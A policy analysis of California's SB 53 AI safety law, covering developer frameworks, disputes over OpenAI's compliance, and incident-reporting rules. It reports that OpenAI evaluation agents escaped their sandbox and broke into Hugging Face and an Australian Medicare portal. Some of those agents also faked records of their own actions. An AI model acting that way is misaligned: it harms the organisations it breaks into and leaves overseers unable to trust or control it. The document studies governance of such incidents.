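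Public pressure may have helped get these cards published, but its effect is hard to separate from the companies' own plans. xAI published a card for Grok 4 in August, about six weeks after the release. Google had already said it would publish one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that card had been public for months when sixty British parliamentarians accused Google later that August of breaking its Seoul commitments. OpenAI did not publish a system card for GPT-4.1 despite criticism.

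Publishing a card also does not mean that a company has started taking safety testing more seriously. A year after Grok 4, xAI got a D- for risk assessment and had stopped answering the Future of Life Institute's survey. The reviewers found that xAI had no procedure linking a breach of its thresholds to a release decision.

The ratings give companies only a weak incentive to publish on time. None of the institute's 37 indicators specifically measures punctuality. The transparency index does have separate indicators for whether a company disclosed its capability and risk evaluations when it released the model, but they account for only two points out of 100. A delay like xAI's could now be a legal matter under SB 53 as well as an embarrassment.

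### Different information for different readers

Developers have real reasons not to publish everything. Details of a biological test could help someone make a weapon, and details of a training method could help a competitor. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) therefore proposed sending different information to different recipients. Several of them worked at Google DeepMind, and another, Thomas Woodside, later defended SB 53 on behalf of one of the bill's sponsors.

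| Information | Government | Other participating developers | Independent experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the developer trains and deploys its models, including future training runs | Yes | No | No |
| Risk assessments, dangerous abilities, incidents and near misses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safeguards and internal risk management, including failures | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In cybersecurity, for example, only the government would learn which data centres a developer used for training. The government, other developers and the experts would all receive the results of security tests and reports of any theft of model weights. The experts would need relevant knowledge and the ability to keep the material secure, and they would advise the government on what developers should report.

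Developers would have a reason to join because they would receive the others' information only if they contributed their own. To reduce the fear of embarrassment, they could report some problems anonymously to the other companies, while the government would know who they were. Each developer could also pay a deposit on joining and get it back in instalments as long as it took part in good faith.

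The events of 2026 support the idea of telling rivals about near misses. If OpenAI had warned other developers on 27 June, when its staff first linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, Anthropic might have searched its own records almost a month earlier.

The proposal protects trade secrets better than it protects the public from dangerous information. Training data and methods would go only to the government, but evidence that a model could help someone make a pathogen would also go to rival companies and outside experts. Kolt and colleagues recognise that malicious actors could intercept this evidence or recipients could misuse it, and suggest that developers might share information about dangerous abilities with only some parts of government. It would make sense to apply the same caution to rival companies and outside experts. A rival needs to know which kind of test can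 reveal a danger, but rarely needs to see the dangerous output.

Confidential reporting also works only if the recipient can use the reports. Kolt and colleagues want government recipients to have technical skill, good security, legal authority and independence, and concede that governments will need time to build this capacity. Until then, a developer could truthfully say it had informed the authorities even if its detailed report went to an office without the staff to understand it.

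Kolt and colleagues suggest shielding companies from liability that arises from taking part in the reporting scheme, because fear of lawsuits could discourage them from reporting problems or even testing for them. But a broad shield could prevent an attorney general from using a company's own report to show that it knew about a danger. A narrower shield could cover prompt reporting of a problem but leave the company liable for the conduct it reported. Kolt and colleagues also propose penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, which any shield would have to leave in place.

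This scheme gives the public no separate role, although developers would presumably keep publishing system cards. If developers used the confidential channel as a reason to publish less, the indexes would have less to score and journalists would have fewer claims to question. This is a practical concern because California and the EU already combine public documents with confidential ones.

Much of what outsiders most need to know would be safe to publish, such as whether OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group objected to a release. For material that has to stay secret, a developer could publish a short notice of what it withheld, why, and which office or evaluator read the full version. A journalist could then ask that office or evaluator whether the public summary was fair.

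## How California law binds developers to their safety frameworks

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but largely leaves them to decide what those frameworks promise. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty against a developer that breaks its framework, whereas journalists and raters can embarrass the developer but cannot fine it.

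### Which developers and dangers the law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) assigns duties based partly on how much computing a developer uses to train a model. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model that it intends to take past the threshold.

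A frontier developer is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Because affiliates count, a rich parent company can't avoid this classification by moving its AI work to a small subsidiary.

The law is about "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

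- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. The definition also excludes information available elsewhere in much the same form.

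These figures are far below the threshold for "severe harm" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A model that might help someone kill 200 people would pose a catastrophic risk under California law, but that harm would fall outside OpenAI's main framework. A developer whose own threshold is higher than California's therefore has to write something extra to comply with the law.

### What developers must publish

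| Document | Who must produce it | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | The public | Review at least once a year; publication of material changes within 30 days |
| Basic transparency report, with the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions | All frontier developers | The public | By the time they deploy a new or substantially modified model |
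| Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Large frontier developers | The public, in the same transparency report | By the time they deploy the model |
| Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |

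A framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside evaluators, the security of unreleased model weights and risks from internal use. But the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each one. For example, OpenAI writes in its Frontier Governance Framework that it "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts, which describes an approach but is a statement OpenAI could hardly violate.

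Lawmakers chose this deliberately. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing two days before the deadline for the bill's final Assembly vote, states that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". By then lawmakers had also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and moved assessments of internal use out of public view.

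A developer can use a system card as its transparency report, and most large developers already published them. SB 53 requires the report only when a developer deploys a model, which does not include sharing it mainly so that others can develop or evaluate it. Developers therefore do not have to publish a report on a model, however dangerous, that only their staff and testers use.

The confidential summaries are supposed to fill that gap. They are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services must limit access to staff who need to know. Developers must summarize "any assessment" of risk from internal use, so a developer that did little assessment would not have much to report.

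Developers may redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Keeping that text helps investigators more than ordinary readers, since the attorney general could later compare it with the published version.

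### False statements and penalties

SB 53 bars all frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bars large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Neither ban applies to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances.

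OpenAI's claim that it monitored "all tool-using inference" by GPT-6 Astra shows how this might work. The system card listed exceptions, so "all" may have been wrong. The attorney general would have to show that the claim was about managing catastrophic risk and that the error was material. Even then, OpenAI would probably have a decent defence, because it could point to the card, published the same day, as a sign that it wasn't trying to hide anything.

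SB 53's good-faith exception covers a developer's statements but not a failure to follow its framework. An honest mistake in following the framework could therefore still be a violation, although good faith might reduce the penalty.

Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on severity. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the biggest it is trivial. The law does not specify how to count violations, so a report that omits three required results might be one violation or three. An official finding that a company had broken its own safety rules would probably hurt most of these developers more than the fine.

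Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. A company that a model has attacked and a watchdog group cannot sue under this part of the law, but they can give the attorney general evidence. The penalties also apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must publish a basic transparency report and must not mislead people about catastrophic risk, but it faces no penalty under this clause if it breaks either rule.

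### When a company writes its own legal standard

SB 53 turns a developer's promises into legal duties by requiring it to "comply with" its own safety framework. Suppose one company's framework promises that outsiders will test every model before release, while another's says that they may. If neither company arranges any tests, only the first has broken the law.

Because California law binds developers to their safety frameworks, company lawyers have an additional reason to prefer cautious wording. The SaferAI researchers had already found phrases such as "may consider" throughout the frameworks of 2025, when a developer that broke a promise risked little more than criticism.

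There is still a serious case for this design. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report by a Carnegie Endowment group led by Scott Singer, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which regulating too early may entrench bad policy and waiting too long may leave the public exposed. Developers have much of the relevant expertise, so SB 53 lets them design their own practices and makes them disclose evidence that officials can check. If California had fixed a list of required tests in 2025, some might have been obsolete by the time OpenAI released Astra. But the argument depends on somebody doing the checking and on developers writing rules clear enough to check.

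A developer can also change its framework. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The state does not have to approve the change, and the law sets no standard for the justification. Because of the 30-day window, a developer could amend a promise internally, act on the new version the next day and publish it weeks later. The attorney general might argue that the old version remained binding until the new one was published, but SB 53 does not settle the point.

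The law fairly clearly does not let a developer excuse a breach by amending its framework afterwards. A company that wants to abandon a promise has to amend the framework before acting against the promise, and then explain the change publicly. This is a modest requirement, but the Midas Project has accused OpenAI of failing to meet it.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Sam Altman called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", Fortune (2026) reported. In the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, however, OpenAI wrote that it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold, but was treating it as High and "activating the associated safeguards".

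The dispute was over which safeguards a High cybersecurity rating required. OpenAI had measures against misuse of the model, including automated monitoring and a programme that gave trusted users greater access. The Preparedness Framework also has safeguards against misalignment, meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project alleged that the rating required these too, and that OpenAI appeared not to have put them in place before release (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

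OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework. It called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the system card. According to the card, the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in its tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

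| Question | The Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the misalignment safeguards? | A High rating in cybersecurity | A High rating in cybersecurity together with long-range autonomy |
| Did GPT-5.3-Codex have long-range autonomy? | OpenAI could not rule it out | No, judging by substitute tests and expert opinion |
| What was the explanation in the system card? | A clarification that should have come before release | A statement of what the framework already meant |

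Nathan Calvin of Encode, which sponsored SB 53, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that a less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently, which made it hard to be confident that the newer model lacked autonomy.

OpenAI said that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests. The evidence was incomplete for both the cyber ability and the autonomy, but OpenAI assumed that the model had the first and lacked the second. Both assumptions might be reasonable, but only the one about cyber ability was cautious. Assuming that the model lacked the autonomy spared OpenAI additional work.

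The word "ambiguous" also matters for SB 53's rule on material changes to a framework. If the framework had always contained the condition about autonomy, OpenAI was only explaining it. Otherwise, OpenAI was adding a condition that removed a safeguard, which would probably be a material change. OpenAI would then have had to publish an amended framework with a justification, and a passage in a system card might not be enough. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 does not specify whether they should interpret frameworks the same way.

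The system card raises a smaller question about misleading statements. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* contrasts OpenAI's introductory claim that it was activating safeguards with the safeguards the group says were missing. A reader who saw only the introduction could easily have assumed that all of the High safeguards were in place. But OpenAI explained its narrower reading elsewhere in the same document, so a charge of deception would be hard to sustain.

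The allegation that OpenAI broke its framework is stronger than the one about deception, though a court could still accept OpenAI's reading. OpenAI knew about the unclear wording before the release, because it had written the clarification, and it could have amended the framework first. That knowledge counts most against the company. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little of companies, which may choose their own plans and change them when necessary, as long as they do not violate the plans or lie about them.

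### Three releases without risk tiers

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to meet SB 53 and the EU rules. The framework sorts models into tiers 1 to 3 by how dangerous they are. In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times by releasing models without publishing their tiers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September did not mention the tiers.

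OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It told Fortune that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explained how its practices fit particular legal requirements. That reply does not directly explain why the tiers were missing.

The cards did contain ratings under the older framework, and some of these are close to the missing tiers.

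| Risk category | Tiers in the Frontier Governance Framework | Nearest rating for Astra under the Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Three, which OpenAI calls "measurable thresholds" | Critical, with a definition almost identical to Tier 3 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Three | High in biology, which closely resembles Tier 2 |
| Loss of control | Three, mostly "exploratory" | No rating for the whole category, though the framework tracks AI self-improvement, which overlaps with it |
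| Harmful manipulation | None set out; the approach is still exploratory | None |

Whether OpenAI promised to publish risk tiers depends on several sentences in its framework. It wrote that it estimates risks "where appropriate and practicable using risk tiers". In a separate section, it wrote that it documents its assessment results in what SB 53 calls a transparency report and also publishes "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reporting.

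The Midas Project can cite these sentences together with SB 53, which requires a large developer's transparency report to summarise the assessments it carried out under its framework and their results. The group can use both to argue that if a framework measures risk in tiers, the tier is the result, so a report that omits it is incomplete.

OpenAI can point out that it never expressly promised to publish a tier for each model. The phrase "where appropriate and practicable" allows it to use no tiers at all, and "details" could mean the test scores and ratings it did publish. Forlini writes that OpenAI committed to different safeguards for each tier, but the framework lists none and refers only to "appropriate" measures that the company tailors to the model.

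The qualifying phrase does little to excuse OpenAI's omission of the cybersecurity tier. OpenAI had just tested Astra against a definition almost identical to Tier 3, so it could have added the tier in one sentence. But the omission did little harm, because anyone who compared the two frameworks could work out the tier. OpenAI had not set out any tiers for manipulation, so it had nothing to publish.

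The main problem is OpenAI's reporting on loss of control. OpenAI wrote in its framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of this risk. If it did so for these models, SB 53 appears to require a summary of the results, whether or not OpenAI expressed them as tiers. If it did not, it was not carrying out an assessment that its framework describes. OpenAI might answer that the material on misalignment in its system cards is a sufficient summary, but readers would still have to guess which tests belonged to the assessment and what OpenAI concluded from them.

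OpenAI may also have recorded tiers in a document the public cannot see. Its framework treats California's transparency report and the EU's Model Report as one document, although the EU version is confidential and the Californian one must be public. Recording a tier only in a report held by the EU AI Office would not satisfy SB 53.

The number of violations is uncertain even if the Midas Project is right. The preview of GPT-5.6 might not count as a deployment if OpenAI shared it mainly for evaluation. If each of the three releases counted as one violation, OpenAI would face at most $3 million in penalties.

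### Two frameworks at the same company

The September dispute arose partly because OpenAI has two frameworks. It presented the legal one as applying "relevant parts" of the Preparedness Framework to particular regulations. OpenAI has some good reasons to keep them separate. The Preparedness Framework uses different definitions of harm and does not depend on a legal computing threshold, and OpenAI says it goes beyond what the law requires in places. The company might also delete its ambitious goals if they all became legally binding.

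Anthropic likewise keeps the safety framework that SB 53 requires separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. It published its reasons when it dropped its pledge to pause development, but SB 53 did not require it to do so if the pledge appeared only in the voluntary policy.

Keeping a separate legal framework can greatly reduce what the law enforces. OpenAI's legal framework does not require the misalignment safeguards that OpenAI and the Midas Project argued about in February. A company in the same position today could say that the disputed clause was never part of its legal duties. That is a simpler defence than the one in OpenAI's reply, reported by Nolan in February, which relied on the company's interpretation of the clause.

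The same applies to OpenAI's promise to halt development of a model that reaches its Critical level. After the Hugging Face attack, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models…* (Nolan, 2026) reported that some experts thought the models involved might have reached a risk category in which OpenAI's policies required a temporary pause. The question came up again in September, when OpenAI rated Astra Critical. But the promise to halt is in the Preparedness Framework, and the legal framework does not require development to stop at its own tier with nearly the same definition.

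Under the legal framework, OpenAI must not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable unless it adds enough safeguards. It may continue developing a model whose remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient, so the attorney general would have to show that this judgement was wrong or that the company never properly made it. Either would be harder than showing that the company kept working after promising to stop.

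The legal framework also covers unreleased models only narrowly. It applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, "in some cases", to internal ones, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer manages risks from internal use. OpenAI's framework mentions these risks but doesn't make clear which internal models it covers.

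The attorney general could try to enforce both documents. SB 53 defines a framework as documented "protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the Preparedness Framework fits that description. OpenAI also writes that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices". OpenAI would reply that the law requires *a* framework, and that it has clearly identified which one it means. No court has chosen between these readings.

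SB 53 partly covers the voluntary documents, because its ban on misleading statements applies to anything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk. If OpenAI claimed to have followed the Preparedness Framework when it knew it had not, the claim could violate that ban. The ban is much harder to apply to a promise that a developer made sincerely and later abandoned, and most of the commitments in these documents are promises about future conduct.

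### What the state has done

California has said little publicly about how it enforces the framework duties. In February, the attorney general's office told Nolan that it was "committed to enforcing" the state's laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation of OpenAI. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reported that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said the same month that it was too soon to judge the law. Attorney General Bonta's lawsuit in November, which a later section covers, was about the Hugging Face attack, not the missing tiers.

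The first official reports under SB 53 are due on or after 1 January 2027. The Office of Emergency Services will report on critical safety incidents and the attorney general on whistleblower disclosures. Both reports will be anonymised, so they may show how much information the state receives but not which companies have kept their promises. The Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions that determine which companies the law covers.

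A regulator that wants to verify a framework will usually need technical help. Evaluators are the obvious source, but Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee that examined SB 53, told Jefferson Public Radio that they can have a conflict of interest because they sign contracts with the companies whose products they evaluate (*‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026). In September, Newsom signed her bill to create a state registry of AI auditors.

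OpenAI has asked for a stricter law too. In August 2026 it proposed that SB 53 should require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for signs that they might break into other organisations' systems, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This would impose a specific safeguard on every developer the law covers, whatever its framework said. (OpenAI was proposing a rule against something its own models had already done, and it had by then started tightening its monitoring, so the rule might cost its competitors more.)

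Ziosi and the rest of the Carnegie group want California to build on SB 53. In their report, published on 10 November, they say the main choices the state must make include how much detail to require in frameworks, which companies to cover, and how to sort information about incidents. They call on California to strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

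The report has influence close to the people who will apply the law. One of its writers, Michael Chen, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services. Another has moved to Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI. Such moves are common in a small field and don't discredit the recommendations, but people who helped interpret the law now work both for the state and for the developers it regulates.

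A clear sentence about autonomy would have settled most of the February dispute with the Midas Project, and one about where OpenAI publishes its tiers would have settled most of the September dispute. But even with more detailed frameworks, the state would still be enforcing whatever a company had chosen to promise. If a company promised to do very little, the added detail would make its compliance easy to verify but would not make anyone much safer.

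Eight days after the Carnegie report, Newsom endorsed a different remedy. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presented recommendations from a state agency and four outside experts, who proposed that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies. A developer could still promise more than the baseline, but it could not avoid it by rewriting its framework or moving a promise to a voluntary document. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the state standards would refer to national and international ones.

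A baseline would need people in government who can write it and keep it current. SB 53 avoided that difficulty by relying on the companies. A baseline seems worth attempting for the few practices that several developers already claim to follow, such as publishing the result of every assessment their frameworks describe. More experimental measurements, such as OpenAI's tiers for loss of control, may be better left to the companies until somebody knows how to make them reliably.

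None of the recommendations was law in early December 2026, and the legislature was due to return on 7 December. Wiblin notes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, an appeal for public support, that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to follow through. Congress could still override the state, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

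## Which incidents must be reported, and to whom

SB 53 lets developers write their own safety frameworks, but the legislature decided which incidents they must report to the state. State officials concluded that the law's short list did not cover the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, so OpenAI had no duty to report the attack to them.

### How the attack came to light

Hugging Face stopped the attack before OpenAI knew that its own models were behind it.

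| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI's incident responders link suspicious agent activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, but advise that it need not stop |
| 9–13 July | The agents carry out about 17,600 hacking actions on the internet and get into Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, having contained the attack, announces it without knowing who was responsible; OpenAI gets in touch to ask about its effects |
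| 19 July | OpenAI finds that its agents attacked its own internal systems, and starts cancelling credentials |
| 20 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, hears that it already has, and realises that its agents were the attackers |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report, and METR and Redwood publish theirs |

OpenAI gave its account of the July dates in a talk at the Black Hat security conference, which Willison summarised in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Hugging Face counted the hacking actions itself, and its figure appears in the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a briefing paper for a hearing on 10 August.

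In its announcement, OpenAI wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That may be true of the activity inside its own network, but OpenAI learned from the victim, Hugging Face, what that activity had led to. By then Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI went public quickly, within a day of connecting the activity to the breach, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

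OpenAI's announcement was voluntary. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* pointed out that California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, but there was no equivalent public duty on a developer whose model did the hacking. When an AI model breaks into a company by accident, the victim may therefore be the only party required to disclose the incident publicly.

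### What SB 53 makes developers report

The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a critical safety incident in four clauses. Frontier developers must report any event that meets at least one of them.

| Clause | The Hugging Face attack | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights: unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, results in death or bodily injury | No reported injuries | No |
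| Catastrophic harm: a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | A cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but no reported harm near the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion | No |
| Loss of control: a developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control of its agents, but there were no reported injuries | No |
| Deception: a frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Some agents faked parts of the record of their own actions | Arguable |

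The deception clause has an exception for behaviour in some evaluations, which matters a good deal here.

A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. This applies to every frontier developer, including those below the $500 million revenue line. The report includes the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. A developer that learns more may amend its report but does not have to.

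Members of the public can report incidents to the same office, so Hugging Face could in principle have filed a report itself. The office must review reports from developers, but it only "may" review reports from anyone else.

SB 53 gives a developer 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The developer must tell an authority suited to the danger, such as the police, and does not have to choose the Office of Emergency Services. But the 24-hour rule applies only to critical safety incidents, and three of the four clauses defining that term require harm to have happened. For example, an escaped agent might get into a hospital's systems without yet hurting anyone. SB 53 would not clearly require the developer to report this urgent danger to anyone unless the agent had also deceived the developer.

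The reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services or the attorney general may share them with legislators and the governor, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. CalMatters (2025) wrote that the state would share the reports, possibly with trade secrets removed, but the statute doesn't require it to. Legislators therefore have no right under this law to see them.

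### Why officials said the attack did not count

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office later said that SB 53 was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

Snow was right, on the known facts, about the three clauses that require injury or catastrophic damage. The agents took data and credentials, and nobody has reported any injuries. The deception clause is harder to judge, and most public accounts of the law describe it too broadly or leave it out.

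The law exempts evaluations only in its deception clause, and only for deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark designed to elicit hacking, not to test whether a model will lie to its developer. The weights, catastrophic-harm and loss-of-control clauses contain no exception for tests, so if the escaped agents had injured someone, OpenAI would have had to report it. KQED overstated the exception when it wrote that the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running", as did Mission Local, which described reportable incidents as ones that happen outside an evaluation.

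On that reading, the exception does not protect OpenAI, and the remaining question is whether the agents' conduct met the rest of the clause. The faked records that METR and Redwood found look like deception. OpenAI could reply that running a hacking benchmark with the usual safeguards turned off invites a model to get around controls of every kind. It could also say that the agents were trying to get a better score, not to keep OpenAI from monitoring them, or that stealing test answers does not demonstrate a greater risk of killing 50 people.

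The last of these replies is the strongest, since the clause requires "materially increased catastrophic risk" and nobody has settled how to demonstrate it. But SB 53 lists a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight among the dangers it covers, and breaking into another company without being told to, then falsifying records, seems like fairly good evidence of that danger. A cautious developer would have filed a report, though a court could easily rule either way on whether the law required one.

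Snow also gave his judgement 16 days before the investigators published their findings about the faked records. The spokesperson's later comment was about cyberattacks in general. The state may have considered the deception clause in private, but it does not mention the clause in its public explanation.

Legislators were not well placed to ask whether the attack had to be reported, because their briefing paper left out the one clause of SB 53 that might have applied. It summarised the law as requiring reports of death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. At the hearing, OpenAI's John Lindsay said he could not give a "categorical legal or policy classification" until the company had finished investigating, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). That was a reasonable answer from a security specialist to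 a legal question. But if the attack did count and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, the reporting deadline had already passed on 4 August.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told the same hearing that the law left "gaping holes" in what the state could learn about a serious cyberattack. She said a loss of control was reportable only if it could foreseeably kill or seriously injure 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. Under the law's text, a single injury is enough. Her complaint still holds, because an agent could cost a company $900 million without injuring or deceiving anyone, and the developer would not have to report it.

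A 2025 California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 described the reporting system as a way to track "severe or high-risk events". The definition failed to serve that purpose in its first test and in several others. Mission Local reported that SB 53 also did not cover the break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's models, or an incident in May in which OpenAI's agents reportedly hijacked a German website.

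### Whether SB 1047 would have covered it

Senator Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047, the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. (In July he had told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was strong. The two opinions are compatible, though one suspects the summer changed the emphasis.)

The text of SB 1047 mostly supports him. It would have given developers 72 hours to report an "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the attorney general. The bill defined this as an event that demonstrably increased the risk of a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The risk had to increase in one of several listed ways, which included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls.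 The definition didn't require anyone to have been hurt, and it contained no exception for evaluations.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face when they had been asked only to solve hacking exercises, and the controls that should have contained them failed. It is less clear whether this demonstrably *increased* the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could argue that the attack only revealed an existing risk, but that reasoning would exclude nearly every near miss, and the definition was written to cover near misses, so Wiener is probably right about the reporting duty.

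The bigger difference might have been timing. Under SB 1047, the reporting period would have started once a developer knew enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. If the server crash of 4 July was enough, OpenAI would have owed the attorney general a report by 7 July, two days before the agents began hacking on the open internet. His office probably couldn't have done much in two days, but having to write the report might have made someone at OpenAI ask whether the evaluations should resume.

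Some of the bill's supporters go further than Wiener's claim about coverage. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, for example, suggested that SB 1047's mandatory audits and other duties could have helped prevent incidents like this one. His claim is much harder to test than Wiener's. The agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, which a yearly audit might not have found. But an auditor might have noticed that staff were not following up on warnings, which was arguably the more important failing.

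### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent accessed a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Straits Times reported in October that OpenAI learned of the access in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

OpenAI therefore waited at least ten days after finding out, and perhaps nearly six weeks, depending on when in August it learned. It had taken one day to announce the Hugging Face attack, but in that case Hugging Face had already published a notice and gone to the police, so OpenAI could not have stayed quiet for long. On 28 July, OpenAI had also written that it would "continue to notify service owners directly" as its review found other accounts that its models had used, but it gave no deadline.

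SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to notify anyone in Australia. Access to a portal does not meet any of the law's harm clauses unless it injures someone or does catastrophic damage. Even if the incident had been reportable, OpenAI would have had to report it to an office in California. The law does not require a developer to warn the organisation its model broke into, or the people whose information that organisation holds.

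### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter deadline. A large developer must report an incident to the state within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the law. But the definition of an incident closely follows California's, so the Hugging Face attack would probably raise the same argument about deception and meet no other part of the definition. The 72 hours would not start unless the developer determined that the attack was an incident.

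The bill that the New York legislature originally passed in June 2025 was broader. It resembled SB 1047 and covered autonomous behaviour that no user had requested, and failures of controls, if they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That version would probably have covered the attack. Amendments agreed with the governor then brought the law close to SB 53. Lawmakers in both states had a definition that would have covered near misses, but ended up with one that mostly covers incidents in which people have been injured or killed.

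The rules for the same facts are quite different under the EU Code of Practice. Developers that sign it must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). They must then send an update every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. For a serious cybersecurity breach, the deadline is five days after the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, so OpenAI would have had to report to the EU AI Office by 25 July.

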